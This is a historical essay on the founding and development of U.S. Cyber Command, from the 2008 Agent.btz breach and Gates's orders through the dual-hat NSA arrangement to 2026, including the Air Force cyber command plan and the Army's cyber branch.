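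Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that Agent.btz ever reached its controllers or delivered a document to them. They also disagreed about who the controllers were. Alexander calls the malware Russian without qualification. Many officials suspected Russia's intelligence service, while others suspected Russian organized crime. An officer who had worked on the operation told Shachtman that the malware's origin was still unclear after months of forensic work. William Lynn, who became deputy secretary of defense in early 2009, insisted that the malware was tied to a foreign intelligence service but granted that it was a weak weapon. He thought this "kind of makes the point" because if something so ordinary could get in, the department needed a new approach.

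The clean-up supports Lynn's argument better than the malware does. Chilton, who was in charge of defending the military's networks, asked how many computers were on them and how they were configured, and he could not get an answer in over a month. This was ten years after John Hamre had asked who was in charge of defending the networks. According to DefenceTalk's summary of a GAO audit, Strategic Command found confusion over command and control while responding to a "major computer infection", evidently this one.

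### What the breach could not have caused

The breach strongly supported some parts of the eventual design but gave no support to others. NSA analysts had found the intruder, and the agency's Tailored Access Operations unit then searched outside the military's systems for new variants so that defenders could prepare for them. Nakashima reports that the episode gave Alexander a platform to argue, as others had before him, that a new command should be able to use the NSA's foreign intelligence to protect military systems.

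JFCC-NW, the network attack body that Alexander also led, proposed ways of disabling Agent.btz on computers outside the military, including some in other countries. Senior officials rejected the proposals because the malware looked like espionage and did not justify so aggressive a response. So the breach gave Gates a reason to bring network defense closer to the NSA, but no new reason to put defense and attack under the same commander.

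That part of the plan rested on older arguments. William Black claimed in the NSA's journal in 1997 that attack, spying and protection drew on a single skill. Chilton told reporters in Washington in May 2009 that nobody in combat separates an army's offensive units from its defensive ones (Rolfsen, 2009, *StratCom wants DoD cyber units joined*). Neither argument depends on any intrusion. The Los Angeles Times reported that, at the time of the breach, most senior leaders wanted to concentrate on better defenses and intelligence, although some favored building the ability to break into other countries' networks. Alexander recalls that the basic dispute of the period was whether the country needed an offensive capability at all. He argued that deterrence was impossible without one.

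### The order of November 12

On November 12, nineteen days after Schaeffer walked into Alexander's office, Gates signed a memo that immediately put JTF-GNO under the operational control of JFCC-NW. Inside Defense, a trade publication that obtained the memo, said it put the Pentagon's main offensive unit in charge of the entire range of military cyber operations. Both bodies stayed within Strategic Command. The services had refused in 1997 to let the NSA run their network defenses, but now the NSA's director ran them through his second post as commander of JFCC-NW.

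The breach explains this order better than any other event does. The order was quick, and it addressed the weakness that the clean-up was exposing by moving defense closer to the people who had found the intruder. It was also simpler than the step Gates had described on October 2, because it put one three-star organization under another and created no new headquarters or rank. Gates had already chosen his goal, and in an emergency he might well have started with the part he could do quickly.

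The presidential election may also explain the haste. Barack Obama had won eight days earlier, and he did not announce that he would keep Gates until December 1. On November 12 Gates may have expected to leave office in January. A successor would not have been bound by the preference Gates had voiced in October, but the order meant the two organizations would already be joined. This motive is a guess, but the election makes it harder to attribute all of the speed to the breach.

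### The directive of June 23, 2009

Gates ordered the command itself seven months later, when he signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009). New infections had subsided early that year, so the alarm was already fading. Proposals often lapse once the officials concerned have calmed down and a new administration has arrived, and this one might have too if the breach had been the only thing driving it. The simplest explanation for its survival is that Gates stayed on in the new administration.

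He instructed Chilton to set up the command "effective immediately" and to submit a detailed plan by September 1. The command was to begin work by October 2009 and to be fully running a year later. Chilton was to close both JTF-GNO and JFCC-NW by then. Gates said he would recommend to the president that the NSA director lead the command as a four-star officer, with a three-star deputy. If the director's post fell vacant, the deputy commander would run the command and the NSA's civilian deputy would run the agency until another general or admiral took over. DISA's director would keep his agency but lose his role as a commander. Fort Meade was the preferred site, subject to the usual legal reviews.

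Gates justified these changes by citing the military's growing dependence on networks and "a growing array of cyber threats and vulnerabilities". He did not mention the breach, but that proves little because officials were still keeping its seriousness quiet. Alexander first spoke of it publicly in June 2010, when he said that a serious intrusion had led the Pentagon to combine its two units under the NSA (The Washington Times, 2010). In a *Foreign Affairs* article that August, Lynn called the breach a turning point in American cyber defense. NDTV described the article as the first official confirmation.

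Both men were speaking in the months when the new command was starting up and officials had to explain it to Congress and the public. A dramatic breach was the best explanation available. Much of the popular story of Cyber Command's origin goes back to what officials said that summer. The U.S. Cyber Command (2020) article on its first ten years still describes Gates taking the 2008 intrusion as a warning and, in the next sentence, ordering the command. Gates did both, but the order of the sentences is not evidence that one caused the other. Shachtman, writing in the same month as Lynn, reported that senior officers had been considering the merger before November 2008 and that Buckshot Yankee had "turbo-charged" it.

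### Alexander's Monday and Warner's October 2

Alexander has described the link between the breach and the command in at least three ways. In 2010 he gave the breach as the reason for combining the units. In 2011 he told Nakashima that it was "a great catalyst". In 2026 he said it prompted a direct order from Gates. The 2011 account fits the evidence best, since it implies that the breach sped up a change that was already possible. It is also the only one of the three that is easily reconciled with the 2007 paper.

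If the fix was ready on Sunday, October 26, it is still entirely plausible that Gates and Alexander spoke on Monday the 27th and that Gates told him to get on with building a four-star command. But Gates had almost certainly thought about the command beforehand, since he could specify its commander's rank three days after the alarm. The order, as Alexander remembers it, also matches the end state that Warner dates to October 2. Most likely, Gates was telling Alexander to carry out an earlier decision, and Alexander thought Gates was making the decision on the call.

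Some of the 2026 version cannot be literally correct. Gates could not create a four-star post over the telephone, because he had to recommend the rank to the president and the Senate had to confirm the officer. In the 2009 directive he gave one person two posts but did not merge the two kinds of authority, and he wrote that he was reinforcing Strategic Command's authorities without expanding them. He assigned Chilton, Alexander's superior on the military side, to establish the command. The discrepancies may be simplifications for a conference audience or a reporter's compression of a longer answer, but they suggest that the story lost some detail over seventeen years of telling.

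Alexander and Warner each have reasons to prefer their own versions. Alexander's credits the NSA's analysts and presents the command as a response to something only they could do. "No one else in the world could have done that," he said of the 42 hours. Warner was writing for the institution, and institutions tend to prefer accounts in which they were planned, as his does. But Warner is very probably right about the order of events. An exact date for a minister's statement is easier to disprove than a remembered telephone call, and a command historian works with the files. His chronology also agrees with Shachtman's 2010 reporting and with Alexander's own words in 2012, neither of which was meant to support it.

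The October 2 statement set a goal, and officials often announce goals they do not reach. Gates knew how little might follow from a secretary's wishes, because he had asked for a legal memo in his first weeks and never received it. In the sixteen months or more between Alexander's paper and the breach, advocates of a unified command had obtained discussions, a review and a stated goal, but no change in who commanded what. That change came within three weeks of the alarm. On this evidence, the breach did not change Gates's mind, though it may well have changed how much resistance he expected to meet.

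### Supporters and objectors

Chilton's support mattered because he had the most to lose. A fully independent command would have taken cyber operations away from him, while a sub-unified command kept them within Strategic Command, which he led. When he argued for a single commander in May 2009, six weeks before the directive, he said the new command should be part of Strategic Command. He also proposed Fort Meade as its likely location, although his headquarters was in Nebraska. The directive required him to hand over some authorities in stages and recommend which ones to keep. Meyerrose, who had wanted a unified command at once, thought the compromise "kind of shot behind the rabbit", but it made Chilton an advocate.

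Chilton also drew a lesson from the breach that did not concern the NSA. He told a conference in May 2010 that a year earlier commanders had regarded cyberspace as a matter for the system administrator or "someone in your outer office". He thought the senior attention that followed the breach had changed this. The department sped up its introduction of a new system for detecting threats on individual computers, and made security training and software updates compulsory. When JTF-GNO closed that September, Chilton said Pollett had "made our networks commanders' business", according to a Pentagon report that CTOvision reposted. These were changes in habits more than in organization, and they seem to be the part of this history that the breach did most to cause.

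The objections that surfaced in June 2009 were mainly to the NSA's role. The Washington Times' *New Cybercom* (2009) quoted John Wheeler, a former assistant to the secretary of the Air Force, who approved of Alexander ("a war fighter in his DNA") but opposed locating the command with the NSA. "Intel persons are not war fighters," he said, and he suggested a headquarters in Texas, California, Colorado or North Carolina. Edward Timperlake, a former Pentagon technology official, accepted that the intelligence agencies had an important role but did not think they should command "all things cyber". By the newspaper's figure, the agencies already received most of the nearly $18 billion the government spent on cyber operations each year. Kenneth deGraffenreid, who had worked in intelligence, answered that the command would have to do both intelligence and warfighting, and that everything depended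 on its leader.

Gates had structured the command so that few of these critics could stop him. Lynn pointed out that a sub-unified command did not need the approval of Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The president would have had to approve a full combatant command. Alexander's two-stage plan thus matched the largest reorganization that a secretary could order on his own. Gates also kept the command's remit narrow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Military command created to oversee cyberspace*, his spokesman Bryan Whitman said that it was "only focused on military networks", and Homeland Security kept the lead in protecting the government's other computers. The harder dispute, over what the military would be allowed to do in other people's networks, was left for the years when Alexander built the command.

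### The advocate and the secretary

Alexander contributed most of the substance. His analysts had found the intruder and devised the remedy, his staff had written down a sequence of steps, and his agency had the site and the skilled people. He already held one of the two posts that Gates combined. This made a merger at Fort Meade the easy choice. But staff under Alexander's predecessors had offered Rumsfeld much the same reasoning in 2004, and Rumsfeld had given the NSA director the attack mission while sending defense to DISA. By 2008 the NSA's argument had hardly changed, but there was a new secretary and new evidence about how well the separate defense was working.

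Gates therefore looks like the decisive figure on whether the command would exist, and Alexander on where it would be and what it could do. It is less clear that Gates was a champion, in the sense of someone who risks reputation and position for a proposal. He ordered a review, named a goal, signed two memos and stayed in office long enough to see them carried out. He seems to have risked little in doing so, and he had two wars to run. He was perhaps something rarer in the record so far, a decision-maker who already agreed with the people trying to persuade him. Clarke never had one, and Minihan found one only after staging an exercise.

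On his book tour in 2014, Gates argued the NSA's case, calling the agency "our primary weapon in this conflict". He blamed the government's failure to settle who should defend the country's critical infrastructure on bureaucratic and political disputes, and on people focused on privacy and civil liberties. As defense secretary, he had been able to settle the equivalent question for his own department by signing an order.

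## Keith Alexander builds the command, 2009–2014, and what outlasted him

When Gates signed the June 2009 directive, Alexander was a three-star general with two small organizations to merge. He had to get most of what the new command needed, including people and permission to act, from others.

### The confirmation and the start of operations

Gates wanted the command to start work in October 2009. Senators had no vote on the command itself, but they could delay it because it could not start without a commander, and they had to confirm Alexander's fourth star. Defense One's *U.S. Cyber Command not ready for prime time* (2010) reported that people widely blamed the delay on a backlog in Congress, which pushed back his hearings, and on the length of the hearings.

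Alexander spent the wait merging the staffs of JFCC-NW and JTF-GNO. They also listed the tasks that full capability would require, as Alexander told a House subcommittee in March 2011. U.S. Strategic Command's *USCYBERCOM Announcement Message* (2010) dates the start of operations to May 21, 2010. The start had slipped by seven months but the October 2010 deadline had not changed, so Alexander had about five months instead of twelve.

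### Declaring the command ready

On September 21, ten days before the deadline, Chilton, still Alexander's superior, advised Gates in a memo not to declare the command fully capable until it could carry out its missions "with acceptable risk" (U.S. Strategic Command, *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM)*, 2010).

Chilton had no complaint about the headquarters. Alexander and Pollett had set up a joint staff and an operations center, taken over the defensive task force's work and arranged support from DISA. But Chilton wrote that there were too few cyber forces to carry out two of the command's other missions, attacking foreign networks and giving other commanders cyber options for their war plans. He also worried about Alexander's authority, because Gates had yet to approve Operation Gladiator Phoenix, which he called the necessary first step toward letting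 Alexander operate and defend the military's own networks.

The memo may have won a short delay. October 1 passed without an announcement, and the department signed the declaration on October 31. Three days later, in *Cyber Command Achieves Full Operational Capability* (2010), the U.S. Department of Defense said the command had completed a number of critical tasks and described its job as directing the operation and defense of the department's networks. It did not mention attack. Secrecy may explain the omission, though attack was also one of the missions for which Chilton thought the forces inadequate. According to Warner, Gates endorsed Gladiator Phoenix only in early 2011, so the department declared the command fully capable some months before it had what its superior headquarters considered the first step.

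The timing may explain why Gates went ahead. JTF-GNO had closed in September, and a postponement would have signaled to every commander that the organization now defending his networks was not ready. Chilton's conditions also had no deadline. The services had to supply the forces, which were not all ready until 2018. If Gates had insisted on adequate forces first, he might have waited eight years. Meanwhile, Alexander would have been requesting people and authority for a provisional headquarters that a new secretary could easily have reconsidered.

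This haste left the command short of staff. It started with just over 500 posts, inherited from its two predecessors, while planners expected the headquarters to need more than 900 by fiscal year 2012. Admiral Michael Rogers, who succeeded Alexander in 2014, told Congress a year later that Alexander's team had built it "by cutting manning to the bone". They had put fighting units first and gone without support functions and institutional infrastructure. Rogers credited them with creating a well-scoped organization that had the authority it needed. By his account, the command had overcome Chilton's worry about authority by 2014 but still lacked enough support staff.

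### The Cyber Mission Force

In early 2012 Alexander told Congress that the command and the country were critically short of people with the right skills. About 11,000 people worked for the command and its service components, but each service organized and trained its people in its own way. A general who asked for help with an enemy's networks did not know even roughly what would arrive, as one asking for an infantry battalion would, and nobody could say how much help the department could offer.

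Alexander proposed the Cyber Mission Force, a set of teams that the services would recruit, train and equip and that his command would direct. Each service would provide a fixed number of teams and fill 42 kinds of job to a common standard. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the force in late 2012 at 133 teams and 6,187 posts. Thirteen teams would defend the country against a major attack on its infrastructure, and 27 would support the plans of other military commanders. Another 25 would support those 40 teams. The remaining 68, just over half the force, would protect military networks, a large defensive share for a command that critics associated with attack.

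An influential congressman publicly told Alexander that the manpower cost was "enormous", but the department kept to the plan. Alexander presented the teams as a way to make network warfare ordinary, so that commanders could train with them and plan around them as they did with any other unit. Moffett had won the Navy over to aircraft carriers in much the same way.

Warner attributes the force to a shortage of talent and differences among the services, not to any particular intrusion. Warnings of danger were frequent, though. In 2012 Leon Panetta, Gates's successor, said that foreign intruders had gained access to the control systems of American infrastructure and warned of a possible "cyber Pearl Harbor". These warnings probably helped Alexander get his 6,187 posts, but they do not explain why the posts were organized into standard teams under a joint command, which he had proposed himself.

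Alexander retired in March 2014, long before the force was complete. The services took until 2016 to create all the teams and until mid-2018 to make them fully operational.

Their first large campaign was against the Islamic State, which had seized parts of Iraq and Syria. Carter, by then secretary of defense, ordered the command into the fight, but later said the command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques". He left office in January 2017, before the ground offensive reached its height, and Warner suggests that this influenced his view. General Joseph Votel, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, praised the command's help in disrupting the enemy's communications.

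The best-known operation of the campaign, Glowing Symphony, took place in November 2016. Operators had found that the Islamic State ran its worldwide media through about ten accounts and servers. In one night they took control of these and locked out the administrators. But some of the targets lay outside Iraq and Syria, so the command had needed approval from other agencies and the White House, and it complained afterward that the process was far too slow. The command now had the people to carry out such an attack, but it still had to persuade officials who had other interests in the target, much as Hayden had a decade earlier.

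### The limits of Alexander's influence

Gates had restricted the command to military networks, but Alexander wanted the NSA to help protect private ones too. Ellen Nakashima reported in The Washington Post in February 2012 that the White House had repeatedly turned down the agency's proposals, largely because of privacy concerns. Press reports also described the White House rebuking Alexander for getting ahead of its policy. Clarke, as a civilian, could resign and criticize the president in public, but a serving general risks his command by making such criticism.

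Obama also restricted what the command could do abroad. In late 2012, at about the time Carter approved the Cyber Mission Force, the president signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, which governed operations outside American networks. It called for the least action necessary against a threat and gave preference to defense and law enforcement. Alexander had persuaded the Pentagon to assign thousands of posts to his plan, but he had much less influence over when anyone would use the force.

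By 2013 Alexander was telling Congress that American offense was the best in the world and that he was confident of deterring a major attack by another state. He also admitted that this did not deter the constant lower-level intrusions into public and private networks. In his last testimony, in 2014, he said that when he arrived at the NSA in 2005 many people had thought of cyber operations as something like nuclear exchanges or commando raids. They had not expected intruders who would settle into networks and take weeks or months to remove. The command proved useful against these intruders, though its founders had mainly planned for a different enemy.

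In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The most damaging early disclosures concerned the agency's surveillance, including its mass collection of Americans' telephone records, and had little to do with Cyber Command. But Alexander ran both organizations, and he became the main public defender of the surveillance programs. That weakened his case for a larger role in protecting private networks, because his proposals depended on public trust in the NSA.

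The leaks also raised doubts about the dual-hat arrangement. In December 2013 a review group appointed by Obama recommended giving the two organizations separate heads, though the White House had announced a few days earlier that it would keep a single head. Alexander left the following March. The NSA said he had agreed on the date before the leaks, so they do not seem to have forced him out. The leaks also did not stop the building of the Cyber Mission Force or reduce its planned size. By then the command depended less on Alexander's reputation than it had in 2010, because the services already had orders to supply the teams.

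### Elevation in 2018

Alexander's staff had proposed in 2007 starting with a sub-unified command and later making it a full one. Obama administration officials began discussing the second step in 2012. The idea became public in early 2016, when Rogers argued for it before the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose chairman, John McCain, agreed with him. Later that year Congress required a full cyber command in the annual defense act.

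After taking office, Donald Trump asked his defense secretary, James Mattis, for a recommendation. Mattis decided to raise the command's status under Rogers's successor, General Paul Nakasone. The change took effect on May 4, 2018, the day Nakasone took over. That August, Congress affirmed that clandestine military operations against adversaries in cyberspace could count as traditional military activities, which kept them outside the rules on covert action.

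The elevation came four years after Alexander retired. Warner does not connect it to any single intrusion, though Rogers and McCain had complained for several years that Russia and China were getting into American networks with few consequences. McCain blamed the Obama administration's timidity. Repeated intrusions kept the proposal under discussion, and Rogers, the command's second head, and McCain, a friendly committee chairman, carried out a plan that Alexander had put on paper.

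Gates's 2010 decision to take network defense away from DISA's director lasted only five years. In 2015 Rogers set up a new headquarters alongside DISA to oversee the daily running and defense of the department's networks, and put DISA's director in command of it. This restored much of the 2004 arrangement for defense, except that the director now answered to Cyber Command.

### One officer, two posts

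The officials who put the new command under the NSA's director meant the arrangement to be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*. The command could borrow the agency's people, buildings and expertise until it had its own. Sixteen years later, one officer still runs both organizations.

The main argument for the dual-hat is speed. When an attack would end the NSA's access to a target, one person can weigh that loss against the value of the attack and decide. Lieutenant General William Hartman, the acting head of both organizations in 2025, told senators that the dual-hat let him move with "speed and agility and unity of effort". A review under the Biden administration also found substantial benefits, according to Nakasone, although he had held both posts himself.

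Opponents doubt that one person can run both Cyber Command and the NSA well. Some in the intelligence agencies think the command hoards the NSA's resources, and others dislike having a uniformed officer in charge of the country's largest spy agency, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026) adds the fear that the command's operations will expose the NSA's tools. Carter's experience in 2016, when Rogers ran both organizations, also counts against the claim that a single head settles such conflicts. Carter complained that the intelligence agencies had delayed or tried to prevent the use of what weapons the command did produce, for fear of losing intelligence. But he may have meant agencies such as the CIA, over which Rogers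 had no authority.

Carter and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, wanted to split the posts in 2016. Rogers thought his command was not ready, and McCain opposed any rush. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Carter and Clapper had also recommended removing Rogers. Obama kept him but publicly endorsed separate leaders for the two organizations after the election. Congress has barred a split until Cyber Command has its own command systems and tools and can operate independently.

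Hayden, the first officer to hold both responsibilities, also came to favor separating them. During Trump's first term, he explained in an interview in *Cutting Cyber Command's Umbilical Cord to the NSA* why Cyber Command and the NSA must eventually part. His second post had come with a small planning staff in 2005, but by the time of the interview it carried responsibility for a force of thousands. He had also left government and had neither organization to protect, so he is a more disinterested witness than any serving director.

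Trump tried and failed to end the dual-hat in the last weeks of his first term, and his advisers considered trying again before his second term. In April 2025 he dismissed Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, and Wendy Noble, the NSA's civilian deputy director. The far-right activist Laura Loomer claimed credit, and members of both parties condemned the firings as political, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

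Under Gates's 2009 plan, each organization's deputy would take over if its top job became vacant. But Trump had removed both the director and the agency's deputy, so Hartman, the command's deputy, ended up running both organizations. Critics of the dual-hat usually stress the workload, but this episode showed at least as clearly the risk that one White House decision could leave both the agency and the command without their leader.

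The administration had planned to review the dual-hat arrangement and perhaps appoint separate heads, but by about September 2025 it had quietly given up, The Record reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other senior officials had concluded that ending the arrangement would take up to three years, and rebuilding the two organizations another three. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the dual-hat on its merits. The others seem to have kept it because it was hard to undo, since Cyber Command still depended on the borrowed support that had justified the arrangement fifteen years earlier.

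In December Trump passed over Hartman and nominated Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, a career special operations officer. Warner observes that the first three commanders all had significant intelligence experience when they took the post. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Rudd, the deputy head of Indo-Pacific Command, had a limited background in cyber operations. In his January 2026 testimony, Rudd cited his experience using signals intelligence and cyber capabilities as a commander in the Pacific. He called the dual-hat "a very effective construct" but promised to keep reviewing it and to advise objectively.

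Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, held up the nomination. Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns about Rudd's experience and his understanding of the limits on surveillance. The Senate confirmed Rudd to both posts 71 to 29 on March 10, almost a year after Haugh's dismissal.

Congress had meanwhile further protected the arrangement in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which bars the department from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the Cyber Command commander's responsibilities and authority. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) interprets this language as preserving the dual-hat. Rudd still held both posts in October 2026.

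The supply of people remains the weaker part of what Alexander left. The services still recruit and train the teams, and leaders agree that the teams' readiness is a serious problem. In November 2025 Hegseth announced CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to give the command more say over training and equipment and to create specialized career tracks. According to MeriTalk's *Sutton*, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, called the plan a foundation for whatever force policymakers choose.

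Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and her allies want to go further and create a separate military service for cyber operations. Rudd warned in January that a new service could distract the military from its adversaries and harm readiness in the short term. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected Gillibrand's amendment 14 to 13 in June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026). The committee's bill would order an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organization and resources to match its growing authority.

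## Champions inside the armed services: the Air Force command and the Army cyber branch

Each service decided for itself how to find and organize the people it supplied to Cyber Command. Two of those choices had champions who never became as well known as Alexander or Gates. An Air Force secretary ordered a large cyber organization, which shrank soon after he left. In the Army, middle-ranking officers helped create a new profession, though they had no authority over how the service organized itself.

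### Michael Wynne's Air Force command

In December 2005 Michael Wynne, the new secretary of the Air Force, added cyberspace to the service's mission statement. The next month he told the secretary of defense that he had begun planning a cyber force, and he set up a task force to advise him on it. Moore (2014), whose Air Force thesis *From Conception to Birth* draws on interviews with several of the generals involved, suspects that Wynne had already made up his mind. In the fall of 2006 many of the service's top generals argued for a numbered air force, a combat headquarters under one of the Air Force's major commands. Wynne wanted a major command, and on November 2 he announced that a four-star general would lead it. None of the officers Moore interviewed had expected this or knew where the fourth star would come from.

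Wynne ordered the creation of a provisional cyber command in September 2007. In June 2008 Gates forced out Wynne and the chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, after airmen unknowingly flew nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana and an investigation found a wider decline in nuclear standards. Their successors halted the cyber plan in August. In October the Air Force settled for a numbered air force, which began work in 2009.

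The nuclear scandal removed the man who had insisted on a major command. Officers in other services also suspected the Air Force of trying to take over the cyber mission, and Moseley had encouraged such suspicions in 2007 by proposing that his service manage every drone designed to fly at 3,500 feet or higher. Moore expected to find such an attempt but found little evidence of one, though a senior officer told him privately that Wynne wanted to show that cyber "rightly belonged to the Air Force".

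However, the people who cut the plan down were mostly Air Force generals. In 2006 they had objected that a major command for cyber would have too little to do and would take resources from their own commands. Wynne overruled them without persuading them, so after he left, no one of their rank had much reason to defend the plan. They also had a more urgent need for a new major command to restore order in the nuclear forces. Weak support within the Air Force therefore seems to have hurt the plan more than suspicion from outside.

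### The Army's unusual choice

The Army created a cyber branch in August 2014. Carl Builder, who wrote about the cultures of the services, compared the Army's branches to guilds. Branches train officers, guide their careers and give them much of their professional identity. Most of the Army's leaders come from the combat arms, such as infantry, armor and field artillery. The signal corps and military intelligence, where most of the Army's cyber specialists then worked, are support branches.

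The Army usually fits new technology into the branches it already has. In 1950 it turned the cavalry into the armor branch. After the Air Force became a separate service in 1947, the Army waited almost four decades to give its own aviators a branch. It made space a specialty that officers enter after starting in another branch. The Army could have treated cyber the same way, or left it to the signal corps and military intelligence.

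Erica Lonergan and Jack Snyder, political scientists at Columbia University, try to explain the decision in *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*. They chose the Army because it was the exception among the services, and they wanted to develop concepts that others could apply elsewhere. In 2022 they interviewed officers and civilians who helped build the branch. They also used earlier interviews by the Army Cyber School's historian and articles that some of the officers had published since 2010. The articles are the most valuable source because they record what the officers wanted before anyone knew how much of it they would get.

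### The explanations they reject

Lonergan and Snyder do not think that a shock produced the Army's cyber branch, and they found little evidence that any particular incident influenced the decision to create it. In the preceding decade, Chinese spies had penetrated Defense Department networks in a campaign called Titan Rain, Russian operators had disrupted networks in Estonia and Georgia, and researchers had uncovered Stuxnet. All the services knew about these events, but only the Army created a new branch. This comparison is close to the one that the fourth of the five tests calls for, and it shows that the events cannot explain why the services acted differently. The events may still help to explain why every service did something, and Lonergan and Snyder accept that they may have encouraged the founding of Cyber Command.

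Outside intervention does not explain the branch either, because civilian leaders let each service organize its own cyber personnel. Rivalry between the services had some effect. When Cyber Command began work, Army leaders felt they had fallen behind the Air Force, which had moved early, so Wynne's campaign may have helped the Army's specialists even though it failed in his own service. But rivalry does not explain why the Army chose an arrangement that none of its rivals had.

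The case against crediting leaders at the top is weaker. Lonergan and Snyder argue that a small group working from below orchestrated the branch. But when they dismiss civilian intervention, they write that military leaders "largely drove the choice", and they name Alexander and General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff. The two statements are compatible if the generals mostly determined that the branch would exist and the officers below them mostly determined what kind of branch it would be. Odierno and a few other generals decided that cyber should have its own branch instead of going to the signal corps or military intelligence. The order that created it gave few details, which left the officers below them room to shape it. Some of those officers had also been arguing for a branch since 2009 and so helped to persuade the generals.

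### Culture entrepreneurs

The study calls these officers "culture entrepreneurs". The term resembles Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, but a culture entrepreneur tries to change what members of an organization think their work is, usually by combining familiar ideas and symbols with new ones so that colleagues will accept the mixture. The officers were both, since they wanted a new branch and wanted to define what belonging to it would mean.

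Most of them had worked on the edges of the signal corps, military intelligence, information operations or the space specialty. They thought of themselves as mavericks and looked for assignments in any unit that did something like cyber operations. Many ended up teaching or doing research, particularly at West Point.

Their opportunity came in 2010, when Alexander told the Army to send him its cyber forces. The Army had none, so someone had to define what such a force would be. "We didn't know what General Alexander meant," recalled Andrew Hall, a retired colonel who had directed the Army Cyber Institute.

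A few generals protected the officers doing this work. Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, who led Army Cyber Command when the Army created the branch, told his subordinates they had to get the culture right. He had them read *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about children trained for a future war, to encourage them to prepare for problems they could not yet imagine.

### A warrior identity

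The officers wanted the Army to see network operators as fighters. They wrote about maneuver and combat power in cyberspace and compared their work to field artillery. Colonel John Conway, whose job in 2013 and 2014 was to build the Army Cyber School, recommended that the branch "divorce itself" from military intelligence and the signal corps, even though most of its skills came from them. Some officers proposed a cyber version of Ranger School, the Army's punishing leadership course.

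The Army cyber branch's champions also chose its name and symbols with care. They called it "cyber" because "cyber corps" would have made it sound like a support branch, such as finance or transportation, which have "corps" in their names, unlike infantry and armor. Faculty at West Point designed an insignia with crossed lightning bolts to resemble the infantry's crossed rifles and the artillery's crossed cannons. "No one asked us for the insignia; we just did it," one of them said. The branch's number, 17, put it between aviation and special forces.

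These details mattered because the combat arms largely run the Army. A support branch can do essential work and still produce few of the generals who decide budgets and promotions. Slayton describes how the people who configure and maintain the military's networks have struggled to gain a fighter's status, because they remove weaknesses rather than attack an enemy. The headquarters responsible for the Defense Department's information network, the DODIN, adopted the phrase "Fight the DODIN" to make the job sound like combat.

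The warrior identity also has a drawback. According to Lonergan and Snyder, Slayton argues that the military's preference for warfighting has led it to neglect security and has made its networks more vulnerable. The founders of the cyber branch wanted their officers trained in defense as well as attack. But they sought respect by stressing how much their work resembled combat, which did little to raise the standing of the people who keep networks running.

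### The career path and its compromises

Hall insisted that the branch have its own lieutenants. If officers joined only in mid-career, he thought, cyber would remain a second specialty. This closely resembles Rosen's view that a new way of fighting needs its own route to senior rank. The officers also wanted their lieutenants to grow into commanders. They appealed to "mission command", the Army's practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Every Army officer already knew the idea, and it suited network operations, where an opportunity may pass before anyone can ask permission.

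Other demands came from the culture of civilian hackers and suited the Army much less. In 2010 Lieutenant Colonels Gregory Conti and Jen Easterly described a hacker as someone who enjoys "creatively overcoming or circumventing limitations". The founders thought junior experts should be able to challenge colonels. They also thought commanders should fill technical posts by skill, regardless of rank, and that a good programmer should be able to write code for 25 years without seeking promotion. Rodney Harris, a sergeant major who advised Army Cyber Command, pointed out in 2013 that a soldier who stays in one place for four or five years without promotion may have to leave the Army. He thought staying in place was right for a cyber soldier. Brigadier General Jen Buckner, the first commandant of the Army Cyber School, asked whether the Army would tell someone with a doctorate in quantum science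 from Stanford to "go lead a platoon".

The Army accepted most of what resembled its existing practices. It classed cyber with the combat arms, took in lieutenants and made cyberspace part of its doctrine on maneuver and firepower. But it kept its promotion system, in which central boards choose who advances and a board may include nobody from the candidate's own branch. Technically able officers have to move into command posts to keep rising. As a result, Lonergan and Snyder report, the Army struggles to fill important leadership posts with people who understand the technology, and its cyber force has trouble with morale and with keeping people. One brigade commander began assessing would-be leaders through mental and physical exhaustion. Officers who had helped build the unit had to qualify for it again, and they called the test the "hunger games".

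Lonergan and Snyder conclude that the entrepreneurs succeeded only where their ideas matched the Army's culture. The founders' own argument may have made it harder to get changes that went against that culture. They had won status by claiming that a cyber officer was "no different" from an infantry officer except in where he operated, which left them in a poor position to ask for different rules on promotion, rotation and physical fitness.

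The founders may not have had a better option. Some of those involved worried that officers who advanced on technical skill alone would not be "sufficiently 'greened'", meaning steeped in the Army, and that other officers would not respect them. A branch of experts with its own rules might have kept its specialists for longer but had even less influence on the generals. The founders got a compromise, and they lost influence over it with time. Conti told Lonergan and Snyder that "culturally, cyber is always an afterthought" and that he doubted the Army could ever accommodate a thriving cyber community.

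### How much depended on Cyber Command

The officers would probably not have succeeded without the joint command. Alexander's request made the lack of an Army cyber force embarrassing, and the Cyber Mission Force then committed the Army to supplying a fixed number of trained teams. Odierno had to find people for the command whatever he thought of the officers' ideas about culture. Lonergan and Snyder mention proposals for a branch from as early as 2009, the year Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command. The idea therefore came before Alexander's request, but perhaps not before the plans for his command.

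But Alexander's command also needed people from the other services, which supplied them without a comparable branch. Cyber Command's needs help explain why the Army had to find a way to supply cyber personnel in those years, and the officers' work helps explain why it chose to create a branch.

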